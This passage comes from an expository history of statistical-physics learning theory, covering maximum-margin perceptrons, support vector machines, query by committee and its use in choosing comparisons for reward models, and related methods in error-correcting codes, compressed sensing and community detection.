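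Other researchers have returned to the problem of control. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, extended Saad and Rattray's calculation from learning rates to other choices, such as the order of easy and hard examples and the fraction of units to switch off at random during training (dropout). *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026) looks for the best schedule for selecting examples. Mignacco and Mori describe their framework as a testbed for finding general principles, which is a reasonable aim because computing the exact schedules still requires knowing the teacher.

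The 1995 equations are also limited to narrow networks, since the number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of hidden units. A student and teacher with 1,000 hidden units each have about 1.5 million changing overlaps. Zhou and colleagues therefore studied networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and tracked the distribution of the overlaps instead of each one. Early in training, the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, and a few equations are enough to describe its progress. No small set of equations describes what happens after the hidden units begin to specialise, but Zhou and colleagues could still estimate when specialisation begins.

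For a typical S-shaped function, the number of examples that one-pass gradient descent needs before the units specialise grows as k³/log k. The number of weights grows only as k², so wider networks need more examples per weight. Calculations for the best possible learner put such transitions at a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, so in this model one-pass gradient descent falls further behind this learner as the network gets wider.

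## Two results that became tools

Most of the improved training rules physicists derived in the 1990s required information about the teacher, which an engineer never has. Two of the field's methods did not need this information. One finds the perceptron with the largest margin, and it helped inspire the support vector machine, one of the leading classifiers after 1995. The other chooses which examples to label, and researchers still use versions of it when they train language models on human judgements.

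### Finding the largest margin

The margin method began as a way to improve memories. Measuring how much damage to a stored pattern a network can repair requires testing an enormous number of starting states, so Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, proposed maximising the margin instead. In a network of N neurons, if no connection is larger than 1/√N, each wrong bit changes a neuron's weighted sum by at most 2/√N. A margin of κ therefore guarantees recovery in one step from up to about κ√N/2 wrong bits. In their simulations with 80 neurons and 40 random patterns, the guarantee covered only about three wrong bits. They assumed that a larger margin would also help the network recover from greater damage over several steps, but left testing this to later work.

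Their algorithm, minover (for "minimum overlap"), starts with all weights at zero. At each step it calculates the overlap y(w·x) for every training example x with label y, and finds the example with the smallest overlap. If that overlap is no larger than a fixed threshold T, minover updates the weights:

w → w + yx/N

Otherwise it stops.

Suppose there are two weights and three examples, which after multiplication by their labels are A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1) and C = (1, −1). We leave out the factor 1/N because it only sets the scale. All overlaps start at zero, and adding A gives w = (2, 1). The overlaps with A, B and C are now 5, 3 and 1. C has the smallest overlap, so minover adds it, and the weights become (3, 0).

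The new overlaps are 6, 3 and 3. The weight vector has length 3, so the examples lie at distances of 2, 1 and 1 from the dividing surface. No perceptron has a larger margin here, because tilting the weights towards either B or C brings the other closer to the surface. Hebbian learning adds each example once and ends with weights of (4, 1), which leave C only 0.73 from the surface.

If the threshold requires more steps, minover alternates between B and C and never uses A again. As the weight vector grows longer, each step changes its direction less, so a higher threshold gives a more exact answer. Krauth and Mézard proved that the margin approaches the largest possible value, κ, as T increases, and that minover stops after at most (2T + 1)N/κ² steps. With 1,000 weights, 500 random examples and T = 10, the bound is about 20,000 steps. The proof holds for any examples that a perceptron can classify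 correctly, however correlated they are. Krauth and Mézard also ran simulations with minover that confirmed Gardner's formula for the capacity at each margin.

Minover can add examples but not remove them. AdaTron, which Joachim Anlauf and Michael Biehl introduced in 1989, keeps a strength for each example and can raise or lower it, though not below zero, until the example lies at the required distance. AdaTron approaches the solution much faster than Minover.

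### From margins to support vector machines

Isabelle Guyon was then a doctoral student in Paris, comparing neural networks with other classifiers. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon (2016) recalls that minover "attracted my attention", though she dates it to 1989 instead of 1987. Her first work on margins at Bell Labs was a minover-inspired method for enlarging the margins of multilayer networks. Vladimir Vapnik, who shared her office, was promoting a different maximum-margin algorithm he had invented in the 1960s. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to implement Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley.

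The linear version worked fairly well, and Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs, which let a classifier have curved boundaries. For example, no perceptron can compute whether two inputs of ±1 have the same sign, but their product is 1 if they do and −1 if they don't. But an image with 256 pixels has about 186 million distinct products of up to four pixels, and each would need its own weight.

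Guyon proposed avoiding these weights with a kernel, an idea from the "potential functions" algorithm that Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had developed in the 1960s. She recalls that Vapnik resisted at first because they had belonged to a competing team at his institute. Because the maximum-margin weights are a sum of labelled examples with strengths a_k, the classifier needs only the dot products x_k·x between training examples and the new input, and a kernel K can replace them:

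output = sign(Σ_k a_k y_k K(x_k, x) + b)

K(x_k, x) = (x_k·x + 1)⁴ equals the dot product of two lists, one for x_k and one for x, each containing all products of up to four inputs, scaled by fixed constants. Computing K directly from the formula takes about 260 multiplications for a 256-pixel image, for each training example with a non-zero strength.

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, combined the kernel with the largest margin. Only the examples nearest the boundary have strengths above zero, like B and C in the small example. The paper calls them supporting patterns, and they later became known as support vectors. Removing any other training example leaves the boundary unchanged, so the classifier would still get that example right. If 50 of 5,000 training examples are supporting patterns, leaving out each example in turn and testing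 on it produces at most 50 mistakes, an estimated error of no more than 1%. This estimate does not depend on the number of weights or on any assumption about a teacher. On one collection of handwritten digits, maximising the margin gave a lower test error than minimising the squared error with the same kind of linear classifier.

The physicists made a limited contribution to this. The 1992 paper cites minover for the idea of maximising the margin, which supports Guyon's recollection. But the paper's algorithm extends Vapnik's own, which he was already promoting. In *Support Vector Machine Software*, Bottou, who was at Bell Labs at the time, lists three steps in the discovery, none of which came from physics: the maximum-margin classifier in the 1960s, the kernel in 1991 and the soft margin in 1994.

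A single mislabelled example near the boundary can shrink the margin or make it impossible to separate the classes. Boser and colleagues dealt with this by inspecting the examples with the largest strengths and deleting the meaningless ones. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik instead used soft margins, which let any example violate the margin with a penalty proportional to the size of the violation. This keeps the optimisation easy. Krauth and Mézard had also suggested accepting a few errors in exchange for a larger margin, but they proposed counting the violations and reducing the count by simulated annealing, a slow random search.

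Physics also gave no guarantee for real data, whereas Vapnik's bounds hold for any distribution. Someone at Bell Labs might well have built the support vector machine without minover, so the machine is better evidence that controlling the margin is useful than that the physicists' theory was needed to discover this.

### Why random examples lose their value

The physicists have a stronger claim to the second tool. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky began by observing that a learner gains less and less from random examples. They illustrated this with a game in which a student tries to guess a teacher's secret number between 0 and 1. Each label tells the student whether a given number is above or below the secret number. The labels so far confine the secret number to an interval of length V. A new random number falls inside this interval with probability V, and if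 it falls outside, the student already knows its label.

A student who guesses at random within the interval has an error of V/3. After P random examples, the average error is 2/(3(P + 2)), or 0.65% for 100 examples. A student who always asks about the midpoint halves the interval with each question, and the error falls below 0.65% after six questions.

The same reasoning applies to perceptrons. As the generalisation error ε falls, the volume of the region of solutions shrinks roughly as εᴺ. A random input is informative only if the remaining solutions disagree about it, which happens with a probability of about ε. A well-chosen input provides a steady amount of information, I, so the two kinds of learning follow different equations:

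random examples: d(ln ε)/dα = −kε, so ε = 1/(kα)

chosen examples: d(ln ε)/dα = −I, so ε falls in proportion to e^(−Iα)

For a student picked at random from the solutions, the constant 1/k is 0.625.

When each label provides the maximum of one bit, every N additional labels halve the error, where N is the number of weights. For a perceptron with 1,000 weights and an error of 1%, getting to 0.5% takes about 62,500 more random labels, but only about 1,000 ideally chosen ones.

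### A committee of students

An ideal question splits the solutions in half, but nobody can measure the halves in a space with thousands of dimensions. Seung and colleagues instead used a committee with an even number of students, each picked at random from the solutions that fit the same training examples. They searched unlabelled inputs for one that half the students labelled "plus" and half "minus", then asked the teacher for its label. As the committee grows, the information per question approaches one bit. With only two students, the error still falls exponentially, but more slowly.

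The replica calculation agreed with simulations and showed that the committee has little advantage while examples are few, because the students still disagree about many inputs and random examples are informative too. Later, most of the effort goes into finding an input they disagree about, because two students with an error of 1% disagree about roughly one input in a hundred.

Constructing the questions directly would be faster. Kinzel and Ruján had proposed inputs at right angles to the student's weight vector, where the student is undecided. But when Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried a different algorithm to construct questions for handwritten characters, many of the images contained no recognisable character, so a person could not label them. A committee that filters real inputs avoids this problem.

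Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, replaced the replica calculation with a proof for committees of two. If each question yields on average at least a fixed amount of information, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. They proved that such a minimum exists for perceptrons, and in a closely related problem it is 0.672 bits regardless of the number of weights.

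They also showed that gaining information is not enough for accurate prediction. Suppose inputs come in two kinds, each with its own unknown threshold. A student could ask only about the first kind, gain a full bit from each question, and never improve on the second. A committee avoids this because it takes its questions from the ordinary stream of inputs. Once the students agree about the first kind, nearly all their disagreements concern the second.

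The committee also provides a stopping rule that needs no labels. On average, two random solutions disagree as often as one random solution is wrong, so a long run of agreement suggests that the error is low. After 10,000 questions, the rule for a 1% error at 95% confidence requires about 2,260 consecutive inputs without a disagreement.

The proof has demanding conditions. The labels must contain no noise, some student must be able to reproduce them all, and the learner must know the probability of each possible teacher in advance and be able to draw students at random from all the solutions. The constants are also loose. Even if each question yields one bit of information, the bound for a perceptron with 1,000 weights to reach 1% error at 95% confidence is about 270,000 labels, more than four times the number typically needed with random examples. The theorem therefore establishes how the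 number of labels grows, but it can't be used to estimate how many to collect.

Practitioners kept the principle and dropped most of the conditions. They usually train a few networks from different starting weights or on different samples of the data, then request labels for the inputs on which the networks disagree most. The Hebrew University's research catalogue lists 1,480 citations for "Query by Committee", twelve times as many as Bar-Ilan's catalogue lists for the eigenvalue paper behind input centring. These figures measure academic attention rather than use, since far more engineers centre their inputs than choose which inputs to label.

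### Choosing comparisons for reward models

Labels are especially expensive when people have to judge the behaviour of an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs from comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. They trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. This rule clearly resembles query by committee, but they did not cite that work and compared the rule to later work on robots, so it is unclear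 whether one led to the other. When they chose pairs at random instead, they found that in some tasks the rule "actually impairs performance". Needing fewer labels would also have saved little money, since 5,000 labels for the Atari games cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

Human preferences violate the condition that labels contain no noise. In the usual model, called Bradley-Terry, a person prefers the better of two outputs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in their rewards. If d is 0.1, the person picks the better output only 52.5% of the time, and the answer provides at most about 0.002 bits of information about which one is better. Once a committee has learned the obvious comparisons, its remaining disagreements tend to be about near-ties like this, so the error cannot keep falling exponentially.

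Some selection rules make this worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that choosing pairs by average entropy, which is highest when each predictor expects a 50–50 answer, favours questions whose answers are random. Disagreement between predictors is a better criterion, because predictors that all expect a 50–50 answer agree.

The number of candidates also matters. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a maze experiment that used 15 of the 100 comparisons each person had answered. Choosing comparisons at random worked slightly better than choosing them by disagreement. With a pool at least ten times larger, choosing by disagreement consistently worked better, presumably because a large pool contains more unusually informative pairs.

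Results for language models in 2026 are mixed. The most favourable come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and a committee of 100 small networks on top of the reward model selected the pair its members disagreed about most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model matched one trained conventionally on 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction came from updating the model as comparisons arrived, since a version that did so but asked about random pairs also beat the conventional method. A larger reward model simulated the human answers, so the reduction with real people could differ. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

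Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that selecting pairs gave no consistent gain over random pairs in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and made each round of questions and updates take about 20 times as long. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. Their rule selected prompts with uncertain responses and then pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. It did not use a committee, so the result is only indirect evidence against choosing by disagreement.

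*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test. It used an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty about responses from 30 language models, and another language model judged the selected pairs. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on two measures: the average of four language benchmarks after DPO, and a separate benchmark for reward models trained on the same comparisons.

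| Pairs selected | Language benchmarks | Reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs was clearly worse than random choice for the language model. For the reward model it was slightly better, but by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. They attribute this to DPO learning best from a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one, which uncertain pairs often lack. As with the two thresholds, how informative a label is can differ from how much it helps with the final task. Rules that favoured large gaps between the responses matched or beat existing methods with as little as one-sixth of the data.

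Selection can also matter less than simpler choices. In simulated robot tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from asking about uncertain pairs, and a significantly larger effect from how much behaviour each comparison covers. Theorists are meanwhile trying to replace the 1997 guarantee for the noiseless case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a selection method with a problem-dependent bound on the number of labels. A developer about to pay for comparisons still has good reason to test any selection rule against random choice first.

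### Tools that need no teacher

Minover uses the margin on the training examples, and query by committee uses the disagreement between trained networks. An engineer can compute both quantities, whereas a learning curve depends on the unknown teacher and the distribution of inputs.

Both methods also specify the next step, either adding a particular example to the weights or asking for a particular label. They remain usable when their original assumptions fail, whereas a learning-curve formula that fails on real inputs doesn't show what to change. Engineers could apply maximum-margin training to handwritten digits without a new calculation for digits, and they can try a committee on noisy labels and measure whether it helps.

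Query by committee came out of the theory of learning curves. Seung and colleagues found that the curve for random examples flattens because the student models already agree about most new inputs. An engineer can check that agreement for each input before having it labeled.

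## The same methods in error-correcting codes and signal recovery

Engineers have made good use of the mathematics behind learning curves, but mostly in communications and signal processing. The calculations there closely resemble those for the perceptron, except that the engineer usually chooses what is random.

### Codes as spin glasses

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can correct errors introduced in transmission. Its rate is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits sent. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which a code can make errors as rare as one likes. If a channel flips 11% of bits at random, its capacity is about one half, so the best codes send about two bits per message bit. Shannon's proof showed that such codes exist, but not how to build them.

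Sourlas (1989), in *Spin-glass models as error-correcting codes*, turned decoding into a problem about magnets. Write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The parity of a group of bits is then the product of their spins, and the sender transmits a list of such products. If all messages are equally likely beforehand, the probability P of a candidate message τ₁, …, τ_N, given the noisy values that arrive, satisfies

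ln P = constant + B₁τ₁τ₂τ₃ + B₂τ₂τ₄τ₅ + …

with one term for each transmitted product. B₁ is positive if the first received value points to +1 and negative if it points to −1, and it is larger when that value is more reliable. Apart from its sign, the sum is the energy of a spin glass whose couplings are the received values. The most probable message is the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy.

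Physicists had already solved one such spin glass, Bernard Derrida's random energy model. In the matching code, the sender transmits the product of every possible group of p message bits. Sourlas, in *Statistical Mechanics and Error-Correcting Codes*, explains that this code reaches Shannon's limit, though only as its rate shrinks to zero. Both p and the message length must grow for the code to reach the limit. Belongie (1994), in *Spin Glasses and Error-Correcting Codes*, tested small versions for NASA and found that the codes "rapidly become impractical". With 20 message bits and groups of five, the sender transmits 15,504 bits, and the receiver must compare about a million candidate messages. Simulated annealing took longer than checking them all.

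The spin-glass picture also suggested a different way to decode. The lowest-energy state is the most probable message as a whole. Averaging each spin at a certain temperature instead gives the most probable value of each bit, which leaves fewer wrong bits. Belongie's simulations confirmed this, although the improvement was small. Coding theorists had published the equivalent algorithm for convolutional codes, a popular type, in 1974.

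### From average spins to a decoder

The codes that approach Shannon's limit in practice came from coding theorists. Robert Gallager described low-density parity-check codes in 1962, and Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux introduced turbo codes in 1993. In Gallager's codes, the transmitted bits must satisfy many randomly chosen parity checks, each involving only a few bits. The decoding algorithm, belief propagation, passes numbers back and forth between bits and checks.

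Suppose a check requires the product of three spins to be +1. From the received values, the second and third spins have averages of 0.9 and 0.8, so they are +1 with probabilities of 95% and 90%. The check then implies an average of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the first spin. If the received value alone gave that spin an average of −0.3, the combined average is

(−0.3 + 0.72)/(1 − 0.3 × 0.72) = 0.54

and the decoder now reads the spin as +1. Each bit combines the evidence from all its checks in this way and sends them updated averages, and the process repeats.

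Physicists knew this calculation from spin glasses. A spin's average depends on the averages of its neighbours, which in turn depend on it. A naive calculation counts the spin's own returning influence as independent evidence. In 1977 Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer found the term that subtracts this influence. Belief propagation avoids the same error by leaving out of each message whatever its recipient supplied. Sourlas points out in *Statistical Mechanics and Capacity-Approaching Error-Correcting Codes* that decoding amounts to solving the physicists' equations by iteration.

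A code of this kind can have two noise thresholds. Belief propagation recovers the message up to the lower one, and the best possible decoder would do so up to the higher one. Physicists calculated the higher threshold from the spin glass's phase transition. The coding theorists Tom Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke calculated the lower one by following the decoder's messages from round to round. Designers can therefore compare codes before building them. In *Error-correcting codes that nearly saturate Shannon's bound* (1999), Ido Kanter and David Saad, who had both worked on neural networks, used insight from the spin-glass picture to construct Gallager-type codes close to Shannon's limit.

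### Recovering a signal from few measurements

Compressed sensing recovers N unknown numbers from fewer than N measurements, which is possible if enough of the unknowns are zero. Images qualify after a suitable transformation, such as those used in image compression, so a medical scanner could finish sooner by measuring less. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknowns:

y_μ = F_μ1 s₁ + … + F_μN s_N

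This is the same problem as learning with a linear neuron, except that the engineer chooses the inputs. The signal s corresponds to the teacher's weights, each row of the matrix F to a training input, and the number of measurements per unknown to the load α.

Let N be the number of unknowns and ρ the fraction of them that are not zero. Without noise, slightly more than ρN measurements are enough in principle, because one can try every set of positions for the non-zero values. With 1,000 unknowns and ρ = 0.4, there are more than 10²⁹⁰ such sets. The standard practical method, ℓ1 minimisation, instead looks for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. At ρ = 0.4 it needs about 0.75 measurements per unknown, and it can take hours on the largest problems.

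Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, introduced a much faster algorithm, approximate message passing. It starts from an estimate x of zero and repeats two steps:

z ← y − Fx + (k/M) z_previous

x ← threshold(x + Fᵀz)

Here M is the number of measurements and k is the number of non-zero entries in x. The threshold function moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest entries to exactly zero. Engineers already used this procedure without the last term in the first line. That term is the echo correction from spin-glass theory, and it adds almost no computing time.

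With the correction, x + Fᵀz behaves like the true signal plus independent normal noise. The variance of this noise is the mean squared error of the current estimate divided by α. If the threshold is λ standard deviations of the noise, the error shrinks towards zero as long as

α > ρ(1 + λ²) + 2(1 − ρ)[(1 + λ²)Φ(−λ) − λφ(λ)]

where Φ and φ are again the normal distribution function and density. The first term is the error in the non-zero entries, which comes from the noise and from the shift towards zero. The second is the noise that gets past the threshold where the signal is zero. The expression in square brackets is also the right-hand side of Gardner's capacity formula at a margin of −λ, because both calculations average the squared distance by which a normal variable passes a limit.

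At ρ = 0.4, the right-hand side is smallest when λ is about 0.55, where it equals 0.75. The formula therefore gives an engineer both the number of measurements needed and the best threshold. Donoho and colleagues found that this number matches the one for ℓ1 minimisation to numerical precision at every density. Experiments with 1,000 unknowns matched the formula. Random Fourier measurements, which are closer to those a magnetic resonance scanner makes, gave comparable results.

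### Seeding the solution

*Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2011) replaced the threshold function with a probabilistic model of the signal, in which each entry is either zero or drawn from a normal distribution. The algorithm estimates the model's parameters from the measurements. If the non-zero values really are normally distributed, the change lowers the requirement at ρ = 0.4 from 0.75 to 0.59 measurements per unknown. Between 0.4 and 0.59, the measurements determine the signal but the algorithm gets stuck in a poor state, as also happens for the perceptron with two-valued weights.

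Krzakala and colleagues compared the stuck algorithm to a supercooled liquid, which freezes once a large enough crystal forms somewhere in it. With an ordinary random matrix, every measurement mixes all the unknowns, so no part of the signal can be recovered first. They divided the unknowns into a chain of blocks, let each measurement cover only one block and its immediate neighbours, and took more measurements of the first block than of the others.

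One test split 50,000 unknowns into 20 blocks of 2,500. The first block had 2,500 measurements and each of the others had about 1,180, or 0.47 per unknown. The algorithm solved the first block quickly. It could then subtract that block's contribution from the measurements shared with the second block, which made the second block solvable too, and so on along the chain. After little more than 300 rounds, it had recovered the whole signal exactly.

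| Method at ρ = 0.4 | Measurements per unknown | Total for 50,000 unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 minimisation | 0.75 | 37,500 |
| Probabilistic model, ordinary random matrix | 0.59 | 29,500 |
| Probabilistic model, seeded matrix (this test) | 0.50 | 25,000 |
| Theoretical limit | 0.40 | 20,000 |

With more blocks, the extra measurements in the first block make up a smaller share of the total, so the total can approach the limit. *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* (2011) proved this for signals whose distribution the algorithm knows. The method also worked on images, whose non-zero values are far from normally distributed.

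The theory also predicts when seeding does not help. *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2012) explains that seeding does not improve ℓ1 minimisation, which already finds the exact minimum of its own criterion and so does not get stuck. Seeding is also unnecessary when the measurements are noisy enough, because the poor state then disappears. At ρ = 0.4, for non-zero values with a variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.001 is enough. Seeding also requires hardware that can make the measurements the matrix calls for, and the paper leaves adaptation to physical constraints for later work.

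Coding theorists had the basic design first. In spatially coupled codes, they linked copies of a Gallager-type code into a chain, so that decoding starts at an end where the bits are easier to determine and spreads from there. Krzakala and colleagues credit both these codes and crystal growth for their design. Other researchers had already tried coupled matrices in compressed sensing and seen an improvement, but they had not come close to the limit. The physicists combined the matrix with a suitable algorithm and explained why the combination works.

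### Randomness by design

Assuming random inputs is justified here because the engineer produces the parity checks or the measurement matrix with a random number generator. For the measurement matrix, the predictions depend only on the mean and variance of the entries, so their exact distribution hardly matters.

The theory mostly doesn't need to assume that messages and signals are random, which in practice they are not. On a symmetric channel, the codes that Sourlas analysed have the same error rate for every message. The threshold for ℓ1 minimisation depends on how many of the signal's entries are zero, not on the values of the rest. The theory still needs an assumption about the noise, which an engineer can measure.

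Engineers can also use the thresholds to work out things they need to know, such as how much noise a code can tolerate or how short a scan can be. Gardner's capacity is just as exact, but few people need to store random labels. Controlling the randomness was not enough to make a code useful, however. Sourlas's 1989 code also satisfied the assumptions of its theory, but it had no practical use because it sent far too many bits and nobody could decode it quickly.

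### Networks that nobody designed

Community detection tests whether the engineer has to control the data at all. The task is to find groups in a network, such as circles of friends, from the links alone. In 2011 Aurelien Decelle and colleagues used spin-glass methods to analyse networks in which the chance of a link depends only on the groups of the two members. Suppose there are two equal groups, and each member has on average a links within their own group and b links to the other. In a large network, the groups are detectable only if

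(a − b)² > a + b

If people have six friends in their own group and two outside it, belief propagation can find the groups better than chance. If they have five in their own group and three outside it, no method can, even though the groups exist.

This work led to a new algorithm in 2013. Spectral methods find groups from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of links, but in sparse networks those eigenvectors often concentrate around a few members with unusually many links. Such a member's influence passes to its neighbours and straight back, like the echo in a spin glass. Carleo and colleagues describe how a simplified (linearised) form of belief propagation gives a different matrix, called the non-backtracking matrix, which is more robust. It includes only paths that never go straight back along the link they have just used.

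Real friendships do not follow the model, since friends of friends are often friends themselves, so the threshold is at best a rough guide to them. Using the threshold also requires knowing a and b, which depend on the groups one is trying to find, whereas the algorithm needs only the list of links. The theory was therefore useful for data that nobody designed mainly because it produced an algorithm. Code designers can rely on the predicted threshold as well.

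Low-rank estimation, which looks for a few hidden directions in noisy data, had a slower start. Suppose a dataset records 1,000 quantities whose variance is 1 in every direction except a hidden one, where it is 1 + θ. In the large-system limit, principal component analysis, the standard method, reveals nothing about the hidden direction until there are more than 1/θ² samples per quantity. If θ is 0.5, it needs more than 4,000 samples. In 1993 and 1994, several groups of physicists used the replica method to calculate the best possible accuracy in models of this type.

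Statisticians later acknowledged these results, but Carleo and colleagues judge that their impact remained limited because the results lacked rigour and nobody understood well how accurate a fast algorithm could be. Interest revived after the work on community detection. Researchers then developed approximate message passing for low-rank problems, and mathematicians proved the replica formulas. The algorithms and proofs arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. But the 2011 results on community detection were not rigorous either, and they inspired a new algorithm within two years, which suggests that the lack of proofs was probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of an algorithm.

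## Why practitioners looked elsewhere

The physicists' theory of neural networks had far less effect on engineers than the closely related work on codes and compressed sensing. A review by Carleo and colleagues, including Naftali Tishby and Lenka Zdeborová, who both helped to build the theory, calls the theory's influence minor. The review dates the field's peak to the early 1990s and says that practitioners and theorists were focused instead on bounds that hold for any distribution of inputs.

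That explanation fits the theorists well but is less convincing for practitioners, most of whom trained their networks and measured the error on held-out examples without calculating any bound. There are several other explanations, and the historical record is good enough to test most of them.

### Journals, conferences and language

Practitioners could have seen a good deal of this work, because physicists presented it at NIPS, the main yearly conference on neural networks. Krogh and Hertz's weight-decay paper appeared there in 1991, with its plot of the peak in test error. Saad and Solla's equations for two-layer networks also appeared at NIPS. Query by committee was a paper at COLT, the conference of the computer scientists who proved worst-case bounds. Practitioners may have missed other results because they were in physics journals that few engineers read. Gardner published hers in *Europhysics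 Letters* and the *Journal of Physics A*, and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby published their long paper on learning curves in *Physical Review A*.

The two groups also worked together. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* had four authors, two of whom, Michael Kearns and Sebastian Seung, worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, as did Vapnik and Le Cun.

Language was still an obstacle. Haussler and colleagues addressed one footnote to "the statistical physicist". Elsewhere they had to explain to readers who knew VC theory why they spent so much effort on finite families of functions, which VC theory handles trivially. They also warned that anyone applying their method must first find the right scale for the problem and estimate how many functions have each level of error, which may take considerable work. Charbonneau gives an older example of the separation between physicists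 and mathematicians. The identity behind the replica method had been in a standard textbook on inequalities since the 1930s, but physicists seem to have reinvented it three times around 1970 without knowing it was there. Mathematicians who have used the theorem since seem equally unaware of the physics.

Learning theory could seem fragmented even to a physicist. *Information Theory and Learning*, a physics thesis from 2000, says there is no such thing as "the 'learning theory'", only several theories with no clear connection between them.

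Unfamiliar language cannot be the whole explanation, because some results reached practitioners despite it. An engineer can subtract the mean from each input without knowing the distribution of eigenvalues, or request labels for inputs on which two networks disagree without having heard of replicas. The language mattered most for results that an engineer had to understand in detail before using them.

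### The lack of proofs

Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, list several reasons why machine learning researchers ignored the physicists' approach. It needs strong assumptions about the data, it is hard to apply, and it takes limits that computer scientists and statisticians don't usually take. It also had a reputation for being "non-rigorous" because of the replica method. Physicists had also needed time to get used to this method. In 1975 Thouless wrote to a colleague that letting the number of replicas go to zero was not his main worry, "as I am learning to accept that".

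Theorists cared about the lack of proofs in the physics approach. Haussler and colleagues avoided the replica method because they wanted rigour, and they produced a theory that kept much of the physics and proved all its results. If the lack of proofs had been the main obstacle, their paper should have removed it. Yet Martin and Mahoney report that when neural networks became popular again more than a decade later, most theoretical work in machine learning still followed the worst-case approach.

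The lack of proofs does little to explain why practitioners looked elsewhere. They were already training multilayer networks by gradient descent with no proof that it would find a good solution, so they had little reason to reject a formula for lacking one. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015) observes that many of the best-performing algorithms of its day came with no guarantees, after years of researchers trying to put machine learning on a sound statistical footing.

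### Random inputs and small data sets

A more serious objection is that a theory's conclusions can depend on the process it assumes generated the data. Leo Breiman, a statistician, spent thirteen years as a consultant and worked on problems such as predicting the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. When he described a new method, the decision tree, to a prominent colleague in the late 1970s, the colleague first asked, "What's the model for the data?" Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, argued that this was the wrong place to start, because conclusions based on a poor model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

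Breiman was criticising academic statisticians, but a teacher perceptron with random inputs is also a data model in his sense. The physicists could reply that they never believed in the teacher and only wanted to see what kinds of behaviour are possible. That is a fair defence of the theory as science, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know which behaviour to expect when training on a particular set of photographs.

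Breiman's paper also shows how small ordinary data sets still were. It compares classifiers on ten of them. Nine have between 8 and 60 input variables, and the tenth consists of handwritten ZIP-code digits, with 256 pixels per image and 7,291 training images. All ten have roughly ten or more examples per variable, and the digits have 28. For single neurons, the storage capacity, the jump to perfect learning and the peak in test error all occur at 2 or fewer examples per weight. Anyone who trained a linear classifier on these data sets was therefore working far from the ratios at which the physicists had found surprising behavior.

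Networks with hidden layers could reach the interesting range, where the number of weights is comparable to the number of training examples. A network with 30 hidden units for the ZIP-code digits has about 8,000 weights, slightly more than the number of training images. In the 1990s, though, only people who trained fairly large networks on fairly small data sets would have reached this range.

Carleo and colleagues write that the number of inputs grew from hundreds to millions after 2000. This growth should have made a theory of very large systems more attractive. But the deep networks that began winning competitions around 2010 were, by their account, essentially the convolutional networks of the 1980s with larger and cleaner data and "a few more tricks and hacks". Engineers had built them without the theory, and still chose their design and settings largely by trial and error. Small computers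 may explain why the theory seemed remote in 1992, but not why it still had so little influence in 2012.

### Neural networks out of favour

Practitioners may have looked elsewhere simply because they had little interest in neural networks, the theory's subject. In Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, historian Thomas Haigh describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s, despite a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s. Some of the doubts about them were technical. According to *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, Stuart Geman and two colleagues argued in 1992 that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception. They believed that a network flexible enough to learn such tasks from scratch would run into the trade-off between bias and variance, so designers would have to build in the important properties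 by hand.

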